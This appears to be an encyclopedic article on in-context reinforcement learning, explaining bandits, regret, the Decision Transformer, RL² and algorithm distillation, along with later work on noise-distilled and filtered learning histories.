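# In-Context Reinforcement Learning in Transformers Trained on Learning Histories

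## Reinforcement learning, sequence prediction and learning within a context

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement at a task through trial, error and reward while a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The model's input holds a log of its own actions and the rewards that followed, and the model acts better as the log grows. Work on the effect dates from 2016. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Laskin and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, only to predict another agent's next action from the log of that agent's learning. The transformers were not rewarded for doing well at any task, but they still improved with practice on new ones.

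### Tasks, rewards and regret

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent should maximize its total reward over time. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. In the general formulation in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent also has an internal state, which it updates after every observation and which the policy takes as input. This matters here because the internal state can change while the weights do not.

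A task is one environment with its own fixed rules. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a rule for rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon (a number of steps). One run from the start to the horizon is an episode, after which the environment resets with the same rules. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

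The simplest interesting task, the multi-armed bandit, has one state and episodes of one step. The name comes from a gambler who faces several identical-looking slot machines, or one-armed bandits, according to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024). Suppose there are two machines, which pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 and otherwise pay nothing. The gambler does not know these probabilities and has 100 pulls.

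A gambler who tries each machine once and from then on pulls whichever has the better average can get stuck on the bad machine. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the good machine pays nothing on its one trial and the bad machine pays. The good machine's average then stays at zero while the bad machine's stays above zero, so the gambler pulls the bad machine 99 times out of 100. This plan exploits (uses what looks best so far) but never explores (tries something in order to learn about it) after the first two pulls. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has paid best and trying options that might pay more. The trade-off arises because the learner's own choices determine which rewards it sees, which is not the case in ordinary prediction problems.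 *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) puts this point at the centre of the subject.

Regret measures what the learner loses along the way. If $\mu_a$ is the expected reward of machine $a$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best machine, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $a_t$ is the machine pulled at step $t$. The unlucky gambler above has a regret of 99 × 0.3 = 29.7. A gambler who spends ten pulls on the bad machine and ninety on the good one has a regret of 3. The 12% chance of getting stuck does not shrink in a longer game, so the obvious plan's expected regret grows in proportion to $T$. The optimal rate for $A$ machines, in the analysis of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, is $\sqrt{AT}$: four times as many pulls only double the regret.

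Good bandit algorithms are quite short. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds to each machine's average payoff a bonus that shrinks as pulls of that machine accumulate, then pulls the machine with the highest total, so it eventually returns to neglected machines. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each machine's chance of paying out, draws one guess per machine, and pulls the machine with the highest guess. Both rules stay the same from the first pull to the hundredth, and only their input, the record of pulls and payoffs, changes. A fixed rule can therefore learn if it takes the history as its input.

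### Predicting the next item

A transformer works on a sequence of items, or tokens. In a language model these are pieces of text; for an agent they can be observations, actions and rewards in the order in which they occurred. In each layer, position $i$ computes three lists of numbers, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and its output is a weighted average of values:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\operatorname{softmax}\left(\{\langle q_i,k_{j'}\rangle\}_{j'\le i}\right)_j\, v_j$$

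The softmax turns the match scores between the query at $i$ and the keys before it into positive weights that sum to one. If, after training, the query at a position concerning machine 2 matches the keys of earlier pulls of machine 2, the output at that position is roughly an average of the payoffs from those pulls.

The restriction $j\le i$ makes the transformer causal, meaning that no position uses information from later ones. The network can therefore learn to predict every next item of a recorded sequence at once, without any prediction using the item being predicted. Its last layer gives a probability for each possible next item, and training reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the item that came next. The network takes in only a limited stretch of the sequence because computation grows with the square of the length. For an agent, that stretch of past observations,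 actions and rewards is the context.

Behaviour cloning is this kind of prediction applied to actions. A network learns to predict each action in a recording of an agent from what came before it. The loss doesn't include reward, so predicting a bad action counts as much as predicting a good one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Decision Transformer*. In their version of a task called Key-to-Door, an agent passes through three rooms and receives a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up the key in the first. A network trained to clone 10,000 recorded runs of random actions succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random play.

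A network stores what it learns in this way in its weights, and changing them usually requires a backward pass, a compute-intensive calculation of how each weight should move. This is called in-weights learning. In-context learning needs only the forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output. A language model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar exercise can often complete the next one without any change to its weights. Laskin and colleagues distinguish this case, in which a person supplies the examples, from a rarer one in which the model learns incrementally from its own trial and error. Only the second is in-context reinforcement learning. In the bandit, for example, the input might hold "machine 1, nothing; machine 2, paid; machine 2, nothing". The network outputs probabilities for the next pull, the result is added to the input, and the same weights then give different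 probabilities.

Laskin and colleagues turn the observation about UCB into a definition of an algorithm. A policy maps an observation to probabilities over actions, and an algorithm is a policy that also takes in a history long enough to span the updates by which a learner improves. By this definition, a network with frozen weights can be a reinforcement learning algorithm, though experiments are needed to determine whether a given network is a good one.

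### The Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, the first well-known attempt to do reinforcement learning by sequence prediction, did not produce in-context learning of this kind. It changed behaviour cloning only by inserting the return-to-go before each state. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come in that recorded episode, so the network learned to predict the action of an agent that was about to earn that amount. At test time the user sets a high target, the network produces the kind of action that went with high returns in the data, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. On the 10,000 random runs of Key-to-Door, this raised the success rate from the clone's 1.6% to 94.6%. Most of that gain came from separating the successful runs from the rest, since a clone trained only on the successful runs reached 95.1%.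 On small Atari datasets, though, the Decision Transformer generally beat clones trained on the best-scoring part of the data.

Decision Transformer can do far better than the average of its training data, but it does not improve with practice. Its context windows were short, at 30 or 50 steps on the Atari games and 20 or fewer on simulated robots. Some of its data did record learning. The Atari set was a 1% sample of the 50 million transitions that a reinforcement learning agent saw during its own training, as it improved. But a 30-step window from that run shows the agent at only one level of skill, so the network never saw a bad attempt followed by a better one that built on it. In Key-to-Door the window covered a whole episode, but the recorded agent acted at random and never improved. Laskin and colleagues hypothesize that models like this fail to improve because their data contains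 no learning or their context is too short to show it. The Decision Transformer experiments alone cannot confirm this.

When Chen and colleagues cut the short context window to a single step, the score on Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They guess that a few dozen steps let the network identify which of the many recorded policies it should continue. The network would then be making an inference from context, but one that gives it little information about what works in the task.

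A second limit is that the method does not improve in context, and Moeini and colleagues leave it out of their survey for this reason. They cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a model with a single trajectory in its context cannot improve on the policies that generated its data or "stitch" parts of mediocre runs into an optimal one. In practice, such a model can sometimes stitch. In a toy path-finding problem, 15.8% of the Decision Transformer's paths were new combinations of recorded segments. But a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still treats difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of the approach.

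The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues is a different method from the Decision Transformer, despite the similar name. The Decision Transformer predicts what a recorded agent did, given the return the agent went on to obtain. The decision-pretrained transformer takes no target return. Its input is a set of interactions from the current task plus one state, and it is trained to predict the optimal action for that state, even if the recorded agent acted differently.

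### RL²: adaptation trained by reward

By then, some networks could already learn from their own attempts with frozen weights, and their training had used reward directly. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented this design at almost the same time. Both used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

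Duan and colleagues draw a task at random from a family, such as bandits with different odds, and let a network play several episodes of it. At each step the network receives the state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and is cleared only when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all episodes of the task. The name RL² refers to the two levels of learning, a slow one that changes the weights over many tasks and a fast one that takes place in the hidden state within a single task.

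The network learns to explore because its objective is the total reward across episodes. Pulling an unknown machine early may reduce immediate reward, but the information gained can increase reward in later episodes. Duan and colleagues note that maximizing this total is equivalent to minimizing regret. A network that ignores its history must treat every task alike, so it loses reward when the best action differs between tasks.

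The trained network did well on small problems. With 5 machines and 100 pulls, it earned 78.7 on average, against 78.0 for UCB and 49.9 for random play. The Gittins index, a method that scores each machine and is optimal under certain assumptions about how future rewards count, earned 78.3. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. In small mazes with a hidden target, its successful runs shortened from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, so it was using what it had found. It sometimes forgot where the target was, though, and searched again.

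Wang and colleagues ran the control that most directly ties such behaviour to reward in the input. They trained a network on 20,000 two-machine bandits of 100 pulls each, froze its weights, and tested it on new bandits. It did better than UCB and Thompson sampling but worse than the Gittins index. These results average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

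Another of their experiments used eleven machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount showed which machine paid 5. Pulling the eleventh first earns 0.55 on average, while guessing blindly among the others earns 1.4. The trained network pulled the eleventh once and then switched to the machine that paid 5. UCB and Thompson sampling cannot use such a clue. The network could because every task in its training had contained the same one. Such specialization also has a drawback, since networks trained on pairs of machines with linked odds did worse when the odds were independent.

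Moeini and colleagues use this difference in training to divide the field into reinforcement pretraining, which includes RL², and supervised pretraining, in which the network only learns to predict actions. Training in RL² rewards the network for learning to learn, which explains why it acquires that ability, but a prediction loss includes no such reward. Supervised pretraining has the practical advantage that the network can train on stored logs without interacting with an environment.

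Duan and colleagues had tried a version of the second kind. To find out why their network lagged with 50 machines and 500 pulls, they trained the same architecture by supervised learning on runs that the Gittins index had generated. The new network matched the index on test problems, so the architecture was capable of the better strategy, and the reinforcement learning that had set the original weights was the bottleneck. They used the result only as a diagnosis, but the method comes close to algorithm distillation, which was named six years later and trains a sequence model to predict the actions in a learner's log. Their logs came from a hand-designed rule for bandits, while Laskin and colleagues used the logs of neural networks that were still learning, including their mistakes.

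## Algorithm distillation: predicting the actions of a learning agent

Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind collected logs from ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Each agent started with an untrained network and adjusted its weights from experience on a single task until it performed well. The team called their method algorithm distillation (AD). Distillation means training one network to reproduce what another does. Earlier work had distilled finished policies, whereas AD tries to distill the learning process that produces them.

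### How the method works

Laskin and colleagues drew thousands of tasks at random from a family of related tasks. On each one, they ran a reinforcement learning algorithm until it converged and saved the run as one long sequence $(o_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,o_T,a_T,r_T)$ of observations, actions and rewards. This sequence is called a learning history, and the algorithm that produced it is called the source algorithm.

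AD does not require a particular kind of source algorithm. The team used UCB for bandits. For small grid worlds they used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy network to favour actions that turned out better than expected. For a three-dimensional maze they used a version of DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to estimate the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

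A whole log is too long for the transformer, so the training program cuts out a random stretch of $c$ consecutive steps, long enough to cross from one episode into the next. The transformer reads the stretch as a row of tokens, three per step, and predicts each action from what precedes it. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(A=a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

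Here $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that the source algorithm took at step $t$ of its run on task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation it had just received, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the log of the run through step $t-1$. In practice the history covers only the sampled stretch up to that point.

This is the behaviour cloning loss with a longer history. Rewards appear only as input, as part of $h$, and the sequence contains no return-to-go, so a user cannot request a high score as they can with the Decision Transformer.

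The transformer was small, with four layers, four attention heads and 64 numbers per token. During training, Laskin and colleagues hid a random 30% of the input tokens, or 50% in the hardest grid world, to keep the network from memorizing individual logs. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, also learned in context when trained the same way, but consistently less well than the transformer.

At test time the weights stay frozen and the context starts empty. As in the bandit example, the context then grows to include the transformer's own actions and the rewards that follow. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the context carries over. Once the context holds $c$ steps, each new step replaces the oldest one.

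### Why imitation might produce improvement

Laskin and colleagues argue that to predict a learning agent's actions accurately, a network must learn the policy improvement operator, the rule that turns a record of how a policy has done into a better policy. They reason that the policy at any moment in a learning history is usually better than the policy some episodes earlier, so a network that only inferred the recent policy from its context and repeated it would always be slightly out of date. The network must also infer how the source algorithm's updates will change that policy. At test time, the context holds the network's own record. If the network outputs what a learner would do after such a record, it plays a little better, and the better episode enters the context for the next prediction.

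This was a hypothesis for the experiments to test, and there are at least two reasons why it could have failed. One is that the loss gives only a weak incentive to model improvement. Suppose the source agent moves towards the goal with probability 0.50 in one episode and 0.51 in the next. A network that predicts 0.50 both times pays an extra loss of

$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.50}+0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.50}\approx 0.0002$$

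per action. The loss that no predictor can avoid, because the move is close to a coin flip, is about 0.69. A network could thus reach a very good loss while missing the improvement altogether. The incentive grows when the context spans more of the learning, and Laskin and colleagues tested both longer contexts and logs with episodes left out.

Each log also omits part of what caused the improvement. A3C ran with 100 actors and DQN with 16. Actors are copies of the agent that play the same task in parallel and feed their experience into one set of weights. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's log separately, so an actor may start moving towards the goal because another actor found it. A network that reads only one actor's log cannot recompute an update that came from another actor's experience. At best it can learn how such logs tend to continue, and it takes an experiment to find out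 whether that is enough to solve a new task.

### The test environments

Laskin and colleagues wanted families of many tasks, with observations that did not reveal the current task and episodes short enough for several to fit in the context. Atari games don't meet the last two requirements, since the screen often shows what to do and an episode can run to thousands of steps.

Dark Room is a 9 by 9 grid with a goal in any one of its 81 cells. The agent sees only its own coordinates, so it can locate the goal only through reward. It starts each 20-step episode at the centre and can move left, right, up or down or stay put at each step. The reward is 1 for each step on the goal cell and 0 for every other step. A harder variant enlarges the grid to 17 by 17 and gives the reward only once, when the agent reaches the goal.

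Dark Key-to-Door takes place in a single 9 by 9 room with an invisible key and an invisible door, unlike the Key-to-Door task of the Decision Transformer experiments, which has three rooms. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding the key and another 1 for then opening the door. Episodes last 50 steps and start from a random cell. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them.

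Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment based on a memory test in which rats search a pool for a submerged platform. The agent receives colour images of 72 by 96 pixels from its own viewpoint and chooses among eight movements and turns. The platform is invisible until the agent reaches it and receives a reward of 1. Patterns on the walls let the agent work out where it is. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the platform can be anywhere, so there are infinitely many tasks.

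The data consisted of 2,000 A3C learning histories for the Dark environments and 4,000 DQN histories for Watermaze. Laskin and colleagues trained each model five times from different random seeds and tested each copy on 20 seeds, for 100 runs per result. Each test run kept one task fixed for 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze.

### A run in the Dark Room

Suppose the goal lies three columns to the right of the centre and two rows up. The shortest path takes five moves, so an agent that knows the way collects a reward on each of steps 5 to 20, for a return of 16. Suppose the context holds 80 steps, or four episodes, and the agent first reaches the goal by chance at step 15 of episode 1. The table shows how the context changes and what prediction the training logs would support. The numbers are invented for illustration.

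| Moment in the test run | What the context holds | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, step 1 | Only the starting position | An average over beginners and experts heading for every possible goal |
| Episode 1, step 15 | 14 positions and moves, all with reward 0 | The moves of an agent that has not found the goal, spread over the five actions |
| Episode 1, step 16 | The same, then a first reward of 1 | The move of an agent standing on a cell that has just paid, with "stay" more likely than before |
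| Episode 2, step 1 | One episode with one or more rewards, then the jump back to the centre | The first move of a learner soon after its first success, leaning right or up |
| Episode 5, step 16 | The last 80 steps, from which the first reward has just dropped out | The moves of a learner with several successes behind it, if the agent has returned to the goal since |
| Much later | Four nearly identical direct runs | Five moves to the goal, then "stay" for the rest of the episode |

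The first row follows from how training samples stretches of a log. A stretch can begin anywhere, so a nearly empty context can precede either clumsy or expert play. The context narrows this down within a few steps, because aimless moves without reward are typical of an early learner and a straight walk to one cell is typical of a late one.

When the model trains on a stretch from the start of a log, the source agent is moving almost at random, so no predictor can do much better than giving each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, which is a loss of $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ per step. On a stretch from the end, the agent repeats its route, and the loss can fall close to zero after the first episode of the stretch. The part from which the model could learn to improve lies between these, where rewards have appeared in the context and the agent's moves are shifting towards the cells that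 gave them.

One visit shows whether a cell holds the goal, so an efficient searcher would not visit an empty cell twice. An A3C agent that has received no reward has almost nothing to learn from, so its early logs contain many repeat visits. A model that predicts those logs well would also waste steps this way.

### Results

AD improved with practice in all the environments. On the Dark tasks it reached the same final return as RL², the recurrent network trained directly on reward over several episodes, and on Watermaze it came within 13% of RL²'s return. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion environment steps and treated its score as an approximate upper limit, because RL² could interact with the environments during training and AD could not. On Dark Key-to-Door, AD came close to the best possible return on tasks that were mostly absent from its training data.

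The hard Dark Room tests exploration most directly, because nearly every reward in the log is zero. AD learned there too, and a moderate amount of label smoothing improved the learning. Label smoothing moves a little probability in the training target from the recorded action to the others. It may have helped by leading the model to try actions it would otherwise almost never sample, although the experiment does not separate this from other effects of smoothing.

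AD also needed far fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues attribute this gain to distilling an algorithm with many actors into a model that acts alone. If A3C's 100 actors each play 1,000 episodes before the policy is good, the algorithm has used 100,000 episodes, but each actor's log shows the whole improvement in 1,000. A model that only matched the pace of one log would seem a hundred times more efficient. AD also beat a source algorithm with a single actor, but only after the team thinned the logs to every tenth episode. The source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher than AD's, but it used a separately trained network for each task, while AD used the same weights for all of them.

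The count of steps leaves out the training needed to produce the logs, which AD relies on to learn new tasks efficiently. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* that AD requires thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs, each liable to instability, before the transformer can train.

Laskin and colleagues also plotted which tokens the transformer attended to in a task with 50-step episodes, once when its 200-step context first filled and again at step 1,900. Both times, it attended to tokens from several episodes when choosing its next action, so it had information from earlier episodes. The plots do not show what it computed from that information. The context lengths behind the main results are less clear. A commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critical forum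 post, calls the paper vague on this point and guesses that the Watermaze context covered one to two episodes.

### Expert distillation and pre-filled contexts

Laskin and colleagues tested whether a transformer with several episodes in its context would learn to adapt from any data. They trained the same network, with the same multi-episode context, on expert episodes only, a method they call expert distillation (ED). ED's return stayed flat or fell over successive episodes in Dark Room, its hard variant and Watermaze, and rose slightly in Dark Key-to-Door.

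They attribute this to the training data, which never show an agent searching for the goal because the expert walks straight to it. At test time the context is empty and the network has to search, a situation unlike any in its training. Dark Key-to-Door was a partial exception because its episodes start from random cells, so the agent sometimes starts next to the key and finds it by luck.

ED's failure shows that a transformer and a long context are not enough. It is weaker evidence for the improvement argument, because learning histories, unlike expert data, show both a policy improving and agents searching. ED could have failed only because its training data contained no searching, in which case its failure would be little evidence that AD had learned to improve policies.

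The experiment with pre-filled contexts avoids some of this difficulty. Laskin and colleagues took segments from the source algorithm's logs on held-out Dark Room tasks, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert play. They put a segment into the context before the first step and let AD and ED continue. ED improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the policy it had been shown. AD improved on every policy until it was optimal or nearly so, and it got there sooner when the starting policy was better.

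So ED could infer a policy from its context and continue it, even a mediocre one. Performance stays about the same from one episode to the next in ED's training data but improves in AD's, and each model's behaviour fits the pattern it was trained on. Since both had the same network and prompt, the difference in behaviour comes from the training data. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AD continues a learning process.

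However, the experiment used only the easy version of Dark Room, where the agent just has to learn the location of one cell. Unless the demonstration is very poor, it already contains some rewards, so a network that had learned only to return to rewarded cells would produce similar curves. This is the core of the objection that the tasks are too alike to show a general learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues report one relevant result, from a bandit test in which the rewarding machines changed between training and testing.

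A person who has a few recorded episodes of a new task, even poor ones, can put them in AD's context to give it a head start, whereas a conventional learner that starts from scratch has no direct way to use them.

### What AD inherits from its source algorithm

Later groups rebuilt AD with other source algorithms, mostly PPO (proximal policy optimization), and their results show how much of AD's behaviour comes from the logs. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, argue that the transformer learns this gradual updating too. After a PPO agent first finds the goal, it needs several updates before it returns there reliably. Its log records many poor moves in the meantime, and AD trains on them as it does on any others.

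To remedy this, they trained the same transformer to predict the next observation, reward and return as well as the action. At test time the program samples several candidate actions, uses the predictions to simulate where each would lead, and takes the first step of the most promising path. The environment's response to an action does not depend on how slowly the source agent learned, so these predictions do not reproduce the agent's slow learning. The planning version did better than plain AD on Dark Room variants and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It also needed far fewer interactions.

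A weak source algorithm also limits how well the distilled model can perform. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, collected PPO histories for Dark Key-to-Door, where rewards are so rare that they had to give PPO its last eight observations to help it explore. AD and their own extension of it both did worse than methods that train on optimal actions or on target returns, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the PPO runs. Laskin and colleagues had reported nearly optimal play in a task of the same design with A3C logs, so the gap is probably due more to the data than to prediction as a training method. Ma and colleagues and Son and colleagues also use small task sets. Both hold out one tenth of Dark Room's 81 goals for testing, or about eight goals.

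*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a method that builds on AD and then trains the transformer with a reinforcement learning objective. The reported gain over plain AD is about 30%, which suggests that imitation alone did not achieve the highest possible return on those tasks.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which the agent must also keep a cumulative cost, such as collisions or excess speed, within a budget. Earlier tests had trained AD on the logs of a reinforcement learner designed for such constraints. AD's return stayed below zero in every episode of two simulated running tasks, and it rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Kwon and colleagues replaced the learner with a hand-built teacher that searches while the budget allows and hands over to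 an expert policy after the first reward or cost. They reason that AD can learn only the behaviour in its histories, and an ordinary learner's log does not show how to search while keeping the cost low. The teacher's log does, but it records a designed switch from searching to expert play instead of the gradual updates that AD was meant to distill.

Results have been poorer where episodes are longer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) gave AD a context of two episodes, between 200 and 2,000 steps, and compared it with other in-context methods on simulated robots and video games with randomly generated levels. None of the methods, including their own, improved with practice on these tasks. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues have since used AD to train a single model across several domains, but they still describe scaling beyond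 toy tasks as an open challenge.

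## What the training data and the context must contain

Laskin and colleagues attribute AD's improvement to training data that shows an agent getting better and a context long enough to show this across episodes. Logs from thousands of reinforcement learning runs take a lot of compute to generate, and long contexts are slow to process. Later groups have therefore looked for the data that takes the least compute to generate and the shortest context that still work.

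### Histories made without a learning algorithm

Zisman and colleagues replaced the learning agent with a fixed policy and a timetable. At every step the demonstrator takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows its policy $\pi$, so the chance that it takes action $a$ after observation $o$ is

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid o)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid o)+\frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

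where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. The noise level $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, which means purely random play, and drops slightly after every action until it reaches 0. The last 10% of the data has no noise, which made training more stable. The resulting record looks like a learning history, with clumsy episodes first and good ones last, but the policy underneath never changes. The transformer trains on these records as it does in AD.

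In the two grid worlds, the policy was a program given the goal's location. For Watermaze, Zisman and colleagues used policies trained with PPO, so that environment still required reinforcement learning, but they needed only the final policies from that training. The transformer improved with practice on unseen goals in all three environments. In the grid worlds, it did about as well as AD trained on real learning histories, and ED did much worse than both.

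This result complicates the explanation of AD. A learning agent moves towards the goal because of earlier rewards. The noisy demonstrator's non-random moves head for the goal from the first episode, and it improves on a fixed schedule whether or not it has found the goal. To predict its moves, a network has to infer where the goal is and how noisy the demonstrator currently is, but it does not have to model how a learner updates. This is enough to produce improvement at test time, because once a reward has revealed the goal, the most likely next move is a step towards it. Rising returns are therefore weak evidence that a transformer has learned the policy improvement operator, since they also appear when no such operator produced the training data.

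In a second set of experiments, the schedule stopped early, so even the best policy in the data acted partly at random. In Dark Room, that policy averaged a return of 6.36, about 40% of the optimum, and the transformer reached 14.08 on new goals. In Dark Key-to-Door, the transformer reached 1.74 out of 2 from data whose best policy earned 1.0. In Watermaze, it reached 0.92 from data whose best policy earned 0.52. Ordinary behaviour cloning on the same data did not generalize to new goals.

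These gains are less surprising than they sound. In Dark Room the noise stopped at 0.5, so the demonstrator still took its intended move with probability 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 and each of the other four moves with probability 0.1. The best move was still by far the most common in the data. A network that infers the goal and leans towards the most common move will beat the demonstrator, because random errors average out, though consistent errors would not. Zisman and colleagues tried to get closer to the case of consistent errors by training a clone on noisy data, at 50% of optimal performance, and adding noise to the clone's policy. The results were just as good. But the clone had learned from an optimal policy with random noise, so its errors were probably still scattered. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a transformer can outperform a demonstrator that is systematically wrong about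 the task.

The data must also meet a minimum quality. In Dark Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues compared demonstrators that reached at most 50%, 30% and 15% of the optimal return. The transformer did worse as the demonstrator got worse. It still outperformed the data at 30% but failed to learn the task at 15%. The 15% demonstrator earned about 0.3 per episode, so it sometimes found the key but almost never opened the door. The data therefore has to contain enough successes at each stage of a task, even if few episodes complete all of it.

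Random actions are dangerous for a robot or a car, so the researchers also tried starting the schedule at $\varepsilon=0.5$, which did not change the result.

### How quickly the recorded agent should improve

A noise schedule lets the experimenter set the pace of improvement directly. Zisman and colleagues varied this pace in Dark Key-to-Door while holding the amount of data and the number of goals constant. With 200 episodes per goal, the transformer beat the best policy in the data. The margin was largest at 2,000 episodes and smaller at 4,000 and 10,000. They suggest that a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data, and that a slow one spreads the improvement so thinly that the transformer can't detect it.

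The explanation for the slow end does not fit the numbers well. The context in this environment held 160 steps, or at least four episodes. At the best pace, the noise level fell by $7\times10^{-6}$ per step, or about 0.001 over a whole context of consecutive steps, so the demonstrator's skill was practically constant within every context. Something other than visible improvement within the context must account for much of the result. The evidence for the peak comes from three training seeds per pace.

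The pace of improvement in a real learner's log depends on how the experimenter records it. When each of A3C's 100 parallel actors has its own log, consecutive episodes in that log are already separated by about a hundred episodes' worth of learning, which is why Algorithm Distillation (AD) needs fewer steps than its source algorithm.

Skipping episodes has a similar effect on the log of a single actor. Laskin and colleagues ran single-actor A3C on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, which left 200 per task. Consecutive episodes in the thinned log are ten training episodes apart, so the transformer learns to improve as much in one episode as A3C did in ten. The context also covers more of the learning history, since four thinned episodes span about thirty original ones.

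Thinned logs, like single-actor logs, leave out some of the evidence behind each change of policy. The transformer can reproduce such a change at test time only if its own shorter record contains enough information to justify it. This is easy in Dark Key-to-Door, where a single reward reveals the location of the key. These experiments don't test whether thinned logs also work in tasks where an agent needs many samples to tell a good action from a bad one.

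Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, applied AD to simulated robots and kept between one in four and one in ten episodes, depending on the task. They report that keeping too few episodes makes in-context learning unstable, while keeping too many requires more compute for training and may also slow in-context learning. They also considered the learning histories an algorithm produces when choosing the source algorithm. PPO improved steadily but slowly, so its histories were long. SAC (soft actor-critic) and DroQ were faster but sometimes lost performance suddenly, and Beaussant and Mounsif worried that the transformer would imitate these collapses.

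### Choosing which histories to keep

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tackled uneven logs by resampling the training set before the transformer sees it. They score each log for improvement and for stability. For a log $\mathcal{D}$ from a task whose highest recorded episode return is $R_{\max}$,

$$\text{Improvement}(\mathcal{D})=\frac{\bar R+(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}},\qquad \text{Stability}(\mathcal{D})=1+\frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}}$$

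$\bar R$ is the log's mean episode return, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are its best and worst returns, and $\bar R_D$ is the average size of its drops from one episode to the next, written as a negative number. The total score is improvement plus $\lambda$ times stability, with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments. On each pass through a task's logs, the program always adds the highest-scoring log to the new training set, never adds the lowest-scoring one, and adds each of the others with a probability in between. It repeats this until the new set is as large as the old one, so good logs appear several times.

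The table applies these formulas to three invented logs of four episodes each, from a task with a maximum return of 16.

| Returns in order | Improvement | Stability | Total | Chance of entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 12, 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0, 12, 4, 16 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 16, 12, 4, 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 0.33 |

The improvement score ignores the order of the episodes, so a log that collapses from 16 to 0 scores as well as one that climbs from 0 to 16. Only the stability score depends on order, and in this example it is higher for the collapsing agent than for the one that improved unevenly. A high improvement score therefore doesn't show that an agent learned, though this may seldom matter in practice because a real learner's log rarely starts at its best.

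The filter still helped in most tests. Chen and colleagues collected 100 PPO logs per task and applied the filter to AD, to the planning version of AD by Son and colleagues, and to the decision-pretrained transformer. On four Dark Room-type tasks, average test return rose by 8.8%, 9.1% and 11.9% respectively. AD's gain came mostly from the basic Dark Room, where it was 25.1%, compared with only 1.8% in Dark Key-to-Door. On eight Meta-World robot tasks, AD gained 11.7% on average and the planning version 46.2%, though each did very slightly worse with the filter on one of the eight. These figures come from three runs per method, so the small gains may be noise.

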